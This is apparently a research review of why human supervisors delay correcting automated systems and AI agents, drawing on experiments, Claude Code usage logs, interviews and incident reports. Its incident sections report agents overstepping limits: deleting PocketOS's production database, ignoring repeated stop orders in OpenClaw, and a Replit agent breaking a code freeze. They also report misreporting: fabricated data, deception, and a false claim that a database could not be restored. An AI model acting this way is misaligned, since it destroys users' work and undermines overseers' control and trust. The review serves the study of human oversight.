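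Dekker and Woods describe this as a double bind. Early intervention is hard to justify because controllers don't yet know which aircraft will be affected and have to restrict many of them. This slows traffic and adds to the controllers' own work, and pilots who see no danger may resist. If the controllers wait until they know more, fewer aircraft need instructions, but the instructions must be detailed and there may be too little time to give them. Dekker and Woods argue that experience can't remove this dilemma, and that an automatic alarm only shifts it to the choice of when the alarm should go off.

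One discussion among six people cannot show how often or how long controllers would wait. The radar pictures were static and the participants' choices had no real consequences, so the experiment mainly shows which difficulties experienced people see in each option. The researchers say their other simulated incidents, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, confirmed that the timing, breadth and depth of an intervention depend on one another.

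Dekker and Woods also found an industrial precedent in a 1976 report on the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands. By their summary, supervisors of newly automated equipment could see little of what the automation was doing and did not know how a manual correction would interact with one the system might already be making. The supervisors frequently let anomalies escalate. Unlike the air traffic discussion, this report concerned real work, but the summary is second-hand and gives no figures.

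### Why early action leaves no proof

When a controller intervenes early, no one finds out what would have happened otherwise. The controller therefore cannot prove that the intervention was necessary, while everyone can see the restrictions and delays it caused.

Dekker and Woods think this could produce a cycle. After a close call, controllers intervene early for a while. Nothing shows afterwards that these interventions were necessary, so the controllers may gradually go back to waiting, until another close call frightens them. Dekker and Woods based this on conversations with practitioners and didn't observe such a cycle over time. The drop and recovery in trust that Ebinger and colleagues measured looks like one such cycle, though it took place within a single drive.

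Anyone who has to defend an early intervention to a manager faces the same problem. If the developer in the database example had interrupted the agent at 10:00:45, she could have used the project notes to prove that the address was wrong, but she could not have proved that the agent would have failed to correct it.

### Five reasons for waiting

These experiments suggest several reasons why someone who could step in might hold back. Some have much better support than others.

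| Reason | Most direct evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting recovery | Kerstholt's students waited longer when declines were more likely to reverse themselves | Shown by experiment |
| Wanting more evidence | Students usually asked for information before treating the runner, and controllers searched for the aircraft's altitude and route | Behaviour shown, effect on delay inferred |
| Fear of making things worse | Controllers said that a partial takeover could increase the danger, and the Hoogovens supervisors were unsure how their actions would interact with the automation | Stated or reported, effect on delay inferred |
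| Cost of taking over | Students paid for information, and controllers worried about their workload | Inferred, since no experiment varied this cost alone |
| Reluctance to reclaim delegated authority | Dekker and Woods expected pilots and airlines to resist restrictions that did not seem necessary | Inferred |

The first two are hard to tell apart, because waiting gives the system time to recover and the supervisor time to learn. One of Kerstholt's comparisons helps a little to separate them. For half of the students, harmless declines always reversed at a fitness level of 50, so anyone who waited until then would know whether the problem was real. For the others, the reversal could come at any level. If the students had been waiting to be sure, the two groups should have waited for different lengths of time, but they didn't. Kerstholt concluded that they were balancing costs against risks.

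Reluctance to reclaim authority has the least evidence. In the air traffic study, the resistance would have come from pilots and airlines, and the controllers expected to have to justify themselves. Nobody tested whether people feel uncomfortable taking back a task they have handed over. Supervisors of AI agents don't face complaints from airlines, but they may have managers who want to see the agent work without help.

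These reasons for waiting can also occur together. A controller may hope that the pilots will correct the problem themselves, want more information, and dread the extra work. An experiment would have to change one reason at a time to separate their effects, for instance by making takeover easier while keeping the chance of self-correction the same.

### How far this applies to AI agents

None of these experiments tested people supervising an agent built on a language model. Drivers can see an obstacle directly and already know how to steer around it. Someone supervising an agent may have to read a long trace to find the error, and may be unable to do the task themselves. Slow diagnosis probably explains more of the delay with agents than with cars.

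Waiting is also more reasonable with many agents than it was in the Volvo experiments. The car was never going to avoid the obstacle, whereas the desktop agents that Duan and colleagues studied recovered from about half of their errors. Each driver also met only one obstacle and had no chance to learn from it, while a person who uses an agent every day sees it make and correct many mistakes. Kerstholt's students, with 90 declines each, were in a more similar position, although a runner's fitness either recovered or didn't, and the students had no reasoning to read and could ask only the runner for an explanation.

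The air traffic study most resembles supervising several agents at once. Each aircraft had its own plan, no one had all the information, and a partial takeover could clash with the others' actions. But a supervisor can often pause a software agent, which a controller cannot do with an aircraft in flight. If nothing else depends on the agent during the pause, the supervisor can gather evidence without letting the problem grow, and the double bind largely disappears. It returns if other agents keep using the faulty result, or if the pause itself causes significant losses.

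But people may not use a pause even when one is available. Most of the maritime students never stabilised a second fault while they dealt with the first, although they could have.

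## How people supervise AI agents at work: usage records, interviews and surveys

Most of the drivers and students in these experiments had one process to watch and little else to do. People who use AI agents at work usually have other tasks, so they may not notice a problem early enough to decide to wait before correcting it. Usage logs record when they step in, and interviews and surveys record how they explain what they do.

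### Interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people interrupt Claude Code. The logs divide each session into turns, which start when the agent begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, as long as the developer in the database example took to notice the wrong file, check the notes and decide. So in half of all turns, a supervisor has little or no time to wait before the agent stops anyway. Supervisors can wait far longer during long turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

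| Behaviour | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom than new users did but also interrupted it more often. According to Anthropic, users start by checking each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, and with experience they shift to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company takes the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring.

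Longer turns could explain the rise in the share of interrupted turns from 5% to 9%. If people interrupt at a constant rate per minute, turns about 1.8 times as long would be enough, without anyone watching more closely. People who dislike the agent may also give up early, which would leave a group of experienced users who differed from the new users from the start.

Users did not state their reasons for interrupting. Claude inferred them from a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and these were the most common:

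| Inferred reason | Share |
|---|---|
| To correct the agent or supply missing technical context | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user's requirements had changed | 5% |

People therefore sometimes interrupt an agent without suspecting an error. The 17% who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive come closest to delayed intervention, because someone who stops an agent for being stuck has usually waited first. The published figures do not show how long.

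Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions give supervisors an easy moment to raise doubts, much as the end of a speaker's turn does in conversation.

### Why an interruption rate says little about timing

Three developers with the same 9% interruption rate could supervise very differently. In 100 turns, one might stop the agent within ten seconds of each of nine errors, another might let nine errors run for ten minutes each before interrupting, and the third might catch nine errors quickly but overlook twenty more. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know when each error began, when the developer became suspicious, and which errors nobody interrupted.

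A falling intervention rate is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have had fewer errors to correct, or they may have waited longer and seen the agent recover more often.

People also correct agents much more often between turns than during them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about 6,000 coding sessions in which users interrupted the agent mid-turn in 5% of interactions but pushed back against its output in 41% of turns. Waiting for a turn to end is sensible when it lasts 45 seconds, but on a 45-minute turn it could let an early error spread through most of the work.

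Approval has become a weaker check since the period the autonomy study covers. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. When the company planted a dangerous command in a test, the share of testers who refused it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users who now rely on the automated check have to interrupt the agent to stop an action the check allows.

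In another report, Anthropic examined whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. The data cover about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

### What happened when developers objected

Tang and colleagues collected logs of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, in which developers worked with agents in a code editor or from the command line. They looked for *misalignment*, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. In one example, a developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages, but the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly.

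GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and extracted possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. A second pass by the same model discarded almost half, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

In 90.50% of the episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. These figures are approximate, because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64 of 100 episodes.

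The developers had objected in every episode, so the low rate of damage does not show that waiting is safe. Tang and colleagues argue that these objections kept the damage small, and that developers will find it hard to provide the same protection as agents take on longer tasks.

Only 1,504 of the episodes (9.33%) had a resolution that was visible in the log. This table covers those episodes, with the counts worked out from the published percentages:

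| Who resolved the problem | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, after the developer pushed back | 1,376 | 91.49% |
| The developer, by taking over | 83 | 5.52% |
| The agent, by correcting itself | 45 | 2.99% |

The 3% figure comes from coding logs of what happened after developers objected, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would recover on its own if the developer waited. If an agent makes a mistake and recovers while the developer says nothing, the episode isn't counted. Duan and colleagues counted every error they could identify and found a far higher recovery rate.

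Agents corrected themselves more often when the computer reported a failure. They corrected about 20% of the visibly resolved problems with running commands, where an error message often appears at once.

Damage was no more common on the command line than in code editors, but it reached further. Of the damaging episodes on the command line, 31% affected the wider project and 8% affected outside systems, compared with 13% and 2% of those in editors. Developers tend to delegate broader tasks from the command line, which may leave more time between checks. The agents and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of less frequent checking.

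Misalignment also tended to recur. It occurred in 51.9% of sessions when the previous session in the same project had at least one episode, and in 33.6% when the previous session had none. As with the clusters of errors within agent runs, this may be partly because some projects are harder than others.

### Why developers leave agents alone

A log cannot show whether a silent developer was waiting, reading or away from the desk. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, asking how they supervise their agents. Twelve of the developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

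The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. One looked at the plan and the result and did not care what the agent did "in between". Another said checking every step would be impractical for anyone who had to move fast. Many divided their work into small tasks, and the researchers suspect this made live monitoring seem unnecessary, because each run was short and easy to check at the end.

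Most of this resembles the stage of delegation that Park and colleagues call Wait, and is not delayed intervention. The developers also checked more closely when more was at stake. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

Some developers relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run or conversation, instead of watching continuously. One had noticed that after half an hour or an hour, an agent "starts doing random things". Similarly, the second most common reason for interrupting Claude Code was that it was slow or stuck. But a developer who relies on run time can't become suspicious until the run has already gone on too long, and a fast agent can do a great deal of damage before then.

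In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers did not watch the agents continuously either. They were testing the agents on standard tasks, so they ran them under fixed conditions and examined the outputs and traces afterwards. This gave them little opportunity to intervene or to deliberately wait. The interviews and the laboratory study are not fully independent, because Passi worked on both.

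### Stopping, restarting and catching up

Stepping in to correct an agent can take a lot of work. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent "doesn't get back on track" when corrected, so the developer stops it, rewrites the request and starts again. Another complained of having to review all the code again after every fix because the agent might have changed other parts. A third spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the agent's code to change something as small as a font size.

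This effort of catching up is part of I, the cost of intervening, in the basic rule. In the earlier example, with a 10-minute correction and 5 minutes of added damage, waiting was the better choice if the chance of recovery was above 0.40. If the developer must also spend 10 minutes rereading the code after any correction, the threshold falls to 0.24, which favors waiting. But if the agent doubles the amount of code while the developer waits, and a later review therefore takes 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 0.46. The effort of catching up is a reason to hold back only if it doesn't grow much while the agent works.

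For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users what they do after an agent fails. One participant discarded all the agent's changes and made the correction by hand. Another stopped an agent that was expanding its task, left the unnecessary work out of the project and went back to discussing the design. This participant now limits time and attempts, and stops an agent that keeps repeating work without progress.

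Both participants had thrown work away, yet one rated the failure "slightly serious" and the other "not at all serious". Both were willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues point out that these ratings do not reflect the work the participants described. A supervisor who judges losses this way when deciding whether to wait will underestimate D, the damage added by the delay. However, programmers can often discard a change with a single command, so the participants may have reserved "serious" for lasting harm.

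### Agents that run on without progress

Mittal and colleagues also analysed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent handled a task differently from how the user expected. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

In the largest category, with 1,017 failures (15.4%), agents kept running or using resources without making meaningful progress. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. In the survey, 11 of the 17 people who rated this category had experienced it.

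Supervisors may be more likely to wait during this failure than during most others. A stuck agent can look much like one working on a hard problem, and waiting another minute loses little time, even though the chance of recovery falls with each step.

Reddit posts can't show how common the problem is, since people are more likely to write about experiences that annoyed or surprised them. None of the seven forms of misalignment that Tang and colleagues identified in the coding logs covers an agent that runs without making progress, and if a developer stops such an agent without comment, there is no objection for the researchers to find.

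### Who catches an error and who fixes it

The fullest record of errors and corrections comes from a physics laboratory. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments, totalling more than 50 hours, in which one scientist directed a team of Claude Code agents. The agents measured films of nanoparticles with an X-ray beam, analysed the results and chose where to measure next.

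The researchers kept every message and used language models to identify who had introduced, caught and fixed the error behind each correction. More than one participant was involved in 59% to 68% of the corrections. The table shows the share of all corrections in which the scientist and the lead agent each caught an error that someone else had introduced.

| Who caught the error | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
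|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist | 18% | 8% | 18% |
| The lead agent | 18% | 25% | 22% |

Another 16% to 29% of corrections came from the lead agent catching its own errors. These shares are much higher than the 2.99% in the coding logs, but the two studies counted different things. Luthra and colleagues included corrections that agents made without any human objection, whereas Tang and colleagues counted only episodes in which a person objected.

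The scientist often caught errors by looking at plots. In the third experiment, the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent had confirmed this setting. The scientist noticed on a plot that the measurements still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, which asking the lead agent about the setting would not have revealed. Another agent then found and corrected the fault in the code.

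A biologist in the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied used a plot in a similar way. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so if the two lines on the plot did not alternate, there was an error earlier in the analysis. But some errors leave the plot looking normal. For example, one programming language counts video frames from zero and another from one, and an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame. A supervisor is unlikely to discover this error by watching the agent or waiting.

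Across all three X-ray experiments, the scientist personally fixed only one error. For the rest, the scientist reported the problem and left the repair to the agents, much as listeners leave it to speakers in conversation. In the coding logs, agents also made the repair in most of the episodes with a visible resolution. These results are more encouraging than the experience of the developer who had to restart after every failed correction, and agents have improved since those interviews. But the coding logs do not show how 90.67% of the episodes ended, so pushback may fail much more often than the visible cases suggest.

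The X-ray results come from one scientist using one system, and language models identified the errors and corrections. A person checked a sample of the reconstructed sequences, including who had done what, and confirmed 62% to 86% of them, depending on the type of sequence and the experiment.

### What people remember

Before showing participants any examples, Mittal and colleagues asked them to describe a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure, and their answers covered 14 of the study's 23 failure categories. When participants read descriptions of the failures, each category matched at least one person's experience. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology had encountered it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

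How often people recalled a type of failure had almost no correlation with how often they recognised it (−0.06). The ranking from Reddit also had almost no correlation with how often people recognised each type (0.03). Developers in interviews may similarly forget many of the occasions when they hesitated or briefly stepped in.

The interviews and the logs give different impressions. The developers described little live monitoring, while experienced Claude Code users interrupted about one turn in eleven. Both may be accurate, since a user can interrupt after just a glance at the right moment. The studies also covered different people, and most of the Claude Code data came from several months after the interviews.

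Survey participants tended to rate more severe types of failure as harder to notice. If they are right, the problems people knowingly leave alone are mostly the milder ones, because they tend to miss the worst ones. But only 187 of the 365 ratings came from people who had experienced the failure they were rating.

People who had experienced a failure considered it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that it was manageable, or the people who suffered most may have stopped using agents and so been missing from a survey of frequent users.

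### Timing the wait

None of these studies reports the time between a supervisor's first suspicion and their intervention. The nearest measurements cover other parts of the timeline.

| Study | What it records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How long a turn lasts and whether the user interrupted it | When the error began and when the user suspected it |
| Tang and colleagues | The order of the agent's mistake and the developer's objection | When the developer noticed, and any silent correction |
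| Luthra and colleagues | The time from the scientist's decision to the first change in the code, typically 3 to 4 minutes | How long the scientist had suspected a problem before deciding |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | Developers' accounts of their habits | The timing of any particular decision |
| Mittal and colleagues | Users' accounts of failures and their responses | The timing of any particular decision |

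The X-ray records show how late an intervention can take effect. The scientist asked for 23 changes to the way the system chose its measurements, such as a new objective or search area. The first measurement to reflect a change typically came 22 minutes after the request. Many of these requests were changes of plan rather than corrections, but a scientist who waits before reporting an error may face a similar delay on top of the wait.

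Some of the coding logs contain timestamps, so researchers could measure how long developers took to object after a mistake, but developers would have spent only part of that time holding back. Mittal and colleagues suggest giving users a quick way to flag unexpected behaviour while the agent is running. These flags could also record when a user first became suspicious, which the logs don't show.

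## What incident reports show

Agents rarely did lasting damage in the coding logs that Tang and colleagues collected, whereas incident databases consist almost entirely of cases where they did. These databases are still a limited source on whether supervisors waited too long, because their editors work mostly from media reports, which tend to describe what an agent did in much more detail than what its supervisor had noticed beforehand.

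### Where the 695 incidents come from

The taxonomy by Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University draws on two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. In June 2026 these held 3,754 records of AI systems that had caused harm or controversy. The researchers searched them for 98 agent products by name, for the tag "agentic", and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 candidates against their source reports and rejected 255, including 52 in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. This check would exclude any case in which someone waited and the agent recovered in time, if anyone reported it at all.

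The search missed some relevant incidents. In a random sample of 280 records that it hadn't picked up, the researchers found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the 2,775 records left out would contain about 230 relevant incidents. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions affect the counts more than the categories.

To build the categories, two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They then coded 139 incidents independently to measure how well they agreed, and divided the rest between them. An incident can belong to several of the 12 categories. Four of these concern what happens once an error has occurred:

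| Category | Incidents | Of these, at high autonomy | Agreement between coders (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 | 0.80 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | 0.91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | 0.79 |

High autonomy means the agent made and carried out decisions while the user only delegated, approved or observed. κ measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

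Nine in ten cases in which nobody intervened in time occurred at high autonomy, which is consistent with agents being able to finish harmful actions before anyone reacts. But in 25 of the 42 cases in which an intervention failed, the user was involved at every step, and typically a chatbot carried on after the user objected. In one of the other 17, an Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

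These counts don't show how often supervisors have too little time, because that would require knowing how many agent runs went wrong, including those nobody reported. Wang and colleagues warn that public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, and draw no conclusions from the relative sizes of the categories.

The categories also don't cover a supervisor who chose to wait. Suppose the developer in the database example had said nothing until the false report went out at midnight. She had noticed the error, had almost fourteen hours to act, gave no command that could fail, and could still send the managers a correction, so none of the categories fits her case. A journalist who didn't know about her suspicion would probably write that nobody caught the mistake, and coders working from that article would put the incident in the first row.

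The researchers coded only what the source reports support, so the counts can't show whether delayed intervention is common or rare. The individual cases offer a little more evidence, because some of the people involved published messages and dates.

### Nine seconds or 48 hours

The clearest case of a supervisor having no time to intervene is the deletion at PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to April 24, 2026. A coding agent in Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that its login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion erased the live database and its backups.

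The access token the agent used had been issued for managing web domains, but it also allowed destructive changes to the live service. A supervisor who knew only its official purpose would have had no reason to worry when the agent picked it up. If the nine seconds cover only the deletion, a supervisor might have become suspicious earlier, while the agent was looking for a token. But the supervisor would have had to watch a routine task live, which few of the interviewed developers did.

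Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that customers could undo the same deletion for 48 hours if they made it through the company's web dashboard. The agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect at once and had no undo. The time a supervisor had to intervene therefore depended on the route the agent took, and reacting faster could not have made up for the missing 48 hours. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

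Railway also recovered the data, so accounts that end with the deletion overstate the permanent loss. The disruption still did considerable harm. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that it lasted more than 30 hours and effectively stopped some of PocketOS's customers from doing business.

### A question, then three orders

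Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent later ignored her commands to stop. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation, which shows when she sent each message.

At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the computer hosting the agent and ended the process.

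This is the only one of these agent cases with a timestamp for the supervisor's suspicion, because she typed it. The screenshot shows times to the minute, so between a moment and almost two minutes passed between her question and her first order. Her question was an attempt to find out what was happening, and was itself a mild intervention. Nothing in her account suggests that she was giving the agent a chance to correct itself.

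Repeating the command used up time, much as waiting would have. Had Yue gone to the computer instead of sending her first question, the agent would have had at least two minutes less to work. But she had no reason to expect it to ignore a plain order, and running to another room would have been a strange first response to an odd message. OpenClaw is documented to finish its current batch of actions before passing on a new message, which may partly explain why the agent did not obey.

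Yue's trust had grown before the run began. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had tried the same arrangement on a test inbox for weeks and it had worked well. Her real inbox was much larger. By her account, its size triggered compaction, in which the program condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more, and her instruction to wait for approval was lost in the process. The test inbox had been an easier task, so success there did not show how the program would handle the real one, just as half an hour of faultless driving did not show the Volvo drivers how the car would handle an obstacle.

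Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

### Days of warning signs at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the software. On July 18, he reported that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

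Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, traces the many signs of trouble back to day 4 of the project, when the agent began overwriting the app without being asked, producing fake reports and putting invented people into the database. On day 7 it admitted to having been "lazy and deceptive". TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Lemkin's complaint on July 17, which it counts as day 8, that the agent had been lying all day and covering up bugs with fake data. Yet he still seemed positive about the tool at the end of that day, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

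Lemkin suspected a problem and could have stopped using the agent, but he did try to intervene during the several days before the disaster rather than simply wait. SaaStr's published account mentions eleven separate warnings in capital letters and repeated orders for a code freeze, a period during which nobody may change the software. The agent kept breaking the freeze, and Replit had no way of enforcing one.

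Continuing to use an unreliable agent is also different from waiting for it to fix a particular error. Lemkin's posts suggest he had other reasons to continue. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes him calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, after more than $800 in extra charges within a few days. "I'm locked in," he wrote. He sounds more like the people in the ship-fire experiments, who were more likely to stay with a task the more they had invested in it, than like someone expecting an agent to recover.

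Lemkin doesn't appear to have seen the deletion happen. In his first post about it, he wondered whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now". The agent later wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds" and had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. Many reports repeat this explanation, but the agent had been inventing data for days, and a language model's account of its own motives is weak evidence in any case.

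The agent then falsely reported that the database could not be restored. Lemkin at first believed it, which could have made the loss permanent, but the next day he reported that the restore function had worked. A supervisor who relies on the agent's answers may therefore give up on recovery too early, as well as wait too long to intervene.

### A recovery nobody can explain

Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had seen an agent go wrong and return to normal earlier that year. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers by chat. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the episode, which lasted from March 31 to April 1, 2025.

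On the first afternoon, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address in the cartoon The Simpsons. By morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

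Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. The agent responded by trying to email Anthropic's security staff several times. Then it recognised that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting, also invented, at which security staff explained that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. After telling employees this story, it went back to normal work.

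The errors were obvious, and the people involved had many hours to stop the agent. They corrected it at least twice, so this isn't a clear example of either delayed intervention or self-recovery. The corrections may have helped it recover, or the date alone may have been enough. Anthropic states that it doesn't know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

Letting the agent run also made more sense here than it would in most businesses. The trial was meant to show what an agent would do if left in charge for weeks, and its email tool couldn't send real emails. With so little at stake, the researchers had more to lose by stopping the agent and missing what it did next than by letting the episode continue.

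A supervisor who saw the agent return to normal might well have relaxed, but the agent's explanation was false and the cause was unknown, so there was no reason to think the next episode would end the same way. The agent had relapsed on a simpler matter, its generous discounts. After an employee questioned them, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

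Yan and colleagues mention both this trial and the Replit deletion as earlier incidents that could prompt a supervisor to reconsider how much to delegate. That lesson is reasonable whether or not anyone noticed an error and waited for a recovery, and neither account shows that anyone did.

### 45 minutes at Knight Capital

Official investigators can demand internal records and question witnesses, which journalists usually can't. One of the best-known investigations of runaway automation concerns Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose order-routing software began flooding the stock market with unintended orders on August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, described what happened in an order published in October 2013.

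A technician had installed new code on seven of Knight's eight routing servers but missed the eighth, where incoming orders activated an old function that the firm no longer used. In 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. The market didn't open until 9:30, so the firm had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault without losing anything, but nobody seems to have noticed it.

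Once trading began, staff realised something was wrong and looked for the cause while the system kept sending orders. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. That activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

The SEC's findings suggest that confusion was the main reason for the delay after 9:30. The SEC describes staff trying to diagnose and repair the system, and gives no sign that anyone expected it to recover by itself. It criticised Knight for having no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident. In the basic rule, D was growing by an average of about $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute investigation with the system still running would have cost around $100 million. The delay did as much damage as a deliberate wait would have, but lowering the staff's expectations of the software wouldn't have shortened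 it.

The failed repair also shows why supervisors may fear making things worse. Stopping the orders was an intervention too, but unlike changing the code, it didn't require understanding the fault.

### Hazards in plain view of Tesla drivers

The taxonomy includes a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The car drove under a truck crossing the highway. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, concluded in 2017 that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash.

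Wang and colleagues classify this crash under dependency, because months of successful use had encouraged the driver to stop supervising. If he wasn't looking at the road, he couldn't have been waiting to see how the car would respond to the truck. But neither the warnings nor how long his hands were on the wheel can show where he was looking in the last seven seconds.

NHTSA later investigated Autopilot on a much larger scale. In the report that closed the investigation in April 2024, it reviewed 956 crashes and set about half aside, for instance because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

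- In 211, the Tesla ran into a vehicle or obstacle ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering without meaning to.

The last group suggests confusion about who was steering. Only the first group could contain delayed interventions. NHTSA found 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. Most drivers braked or steered very late or not at all.

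In 2022, at an earlier stage of the investigation, NHTSA examined collisions at emergency scenes. In the collisions with video, the scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 collisions with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

These figures show that drivers often had time to act, but not that they suspected anything. A driver looking at a phone can produce the same vehicle data as one who is watching the obstacle and expecting the car to brake. Inaction until the last two seconds is also hard to interpret, because the typical driver in the Volvo experiments started to steer less than two seconds before reaching the object, and most drivers still avoided it.

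NHTSA concluded that drivers weren't sufficiently engaged and that Autopilot's warnings didn't keep them attentive. It also described a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The findings therefore suggest that drivers were inattentive because they expected too much of the system. Some drivers may have seen the hazard and relied on the car to handle it, as the Volvo drivers did, but establishing this would require eye-tracking or interviews soon after the crash.

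### How the ending changes the story

Readers of an incident report know the outcome, which makes the early signs look more conclusive than they were. The invented people in Lemkin's database now look like a warning that the agent would destroy it, but when he found them, they were a nuisance in a project that was otherwise going quickly.

Incident reports can show how often a disaster had warning signs. What the supervisor needs to know is how often such signs lead to a disaster, and these two numbers can be very different. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 10,000 projects lose a database, and that nine of the 10 had earlier produced fake data. If 2,000 of the other projects had also produced fake data, the chance that a project with this warning sign loses its database is

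9 / (9 + 2,000) ≈ 0.45%.

Without the warning sign, the chance is one in 7,991, or about 0.01%. Fake data would therefore be a serious warning, raising the risk about 36 times, but more than 99% of the supervisors who ignored it would still have no incident. At a 0.45% risk, it is reasonable to take precautions that require little effort, such as an independent backup, and to stop if the possible loss is large enough to make that risk unacceptable. This is a more modest conclusion than someone would draw from the nine incident reports alone, which would make continuing look reckless.

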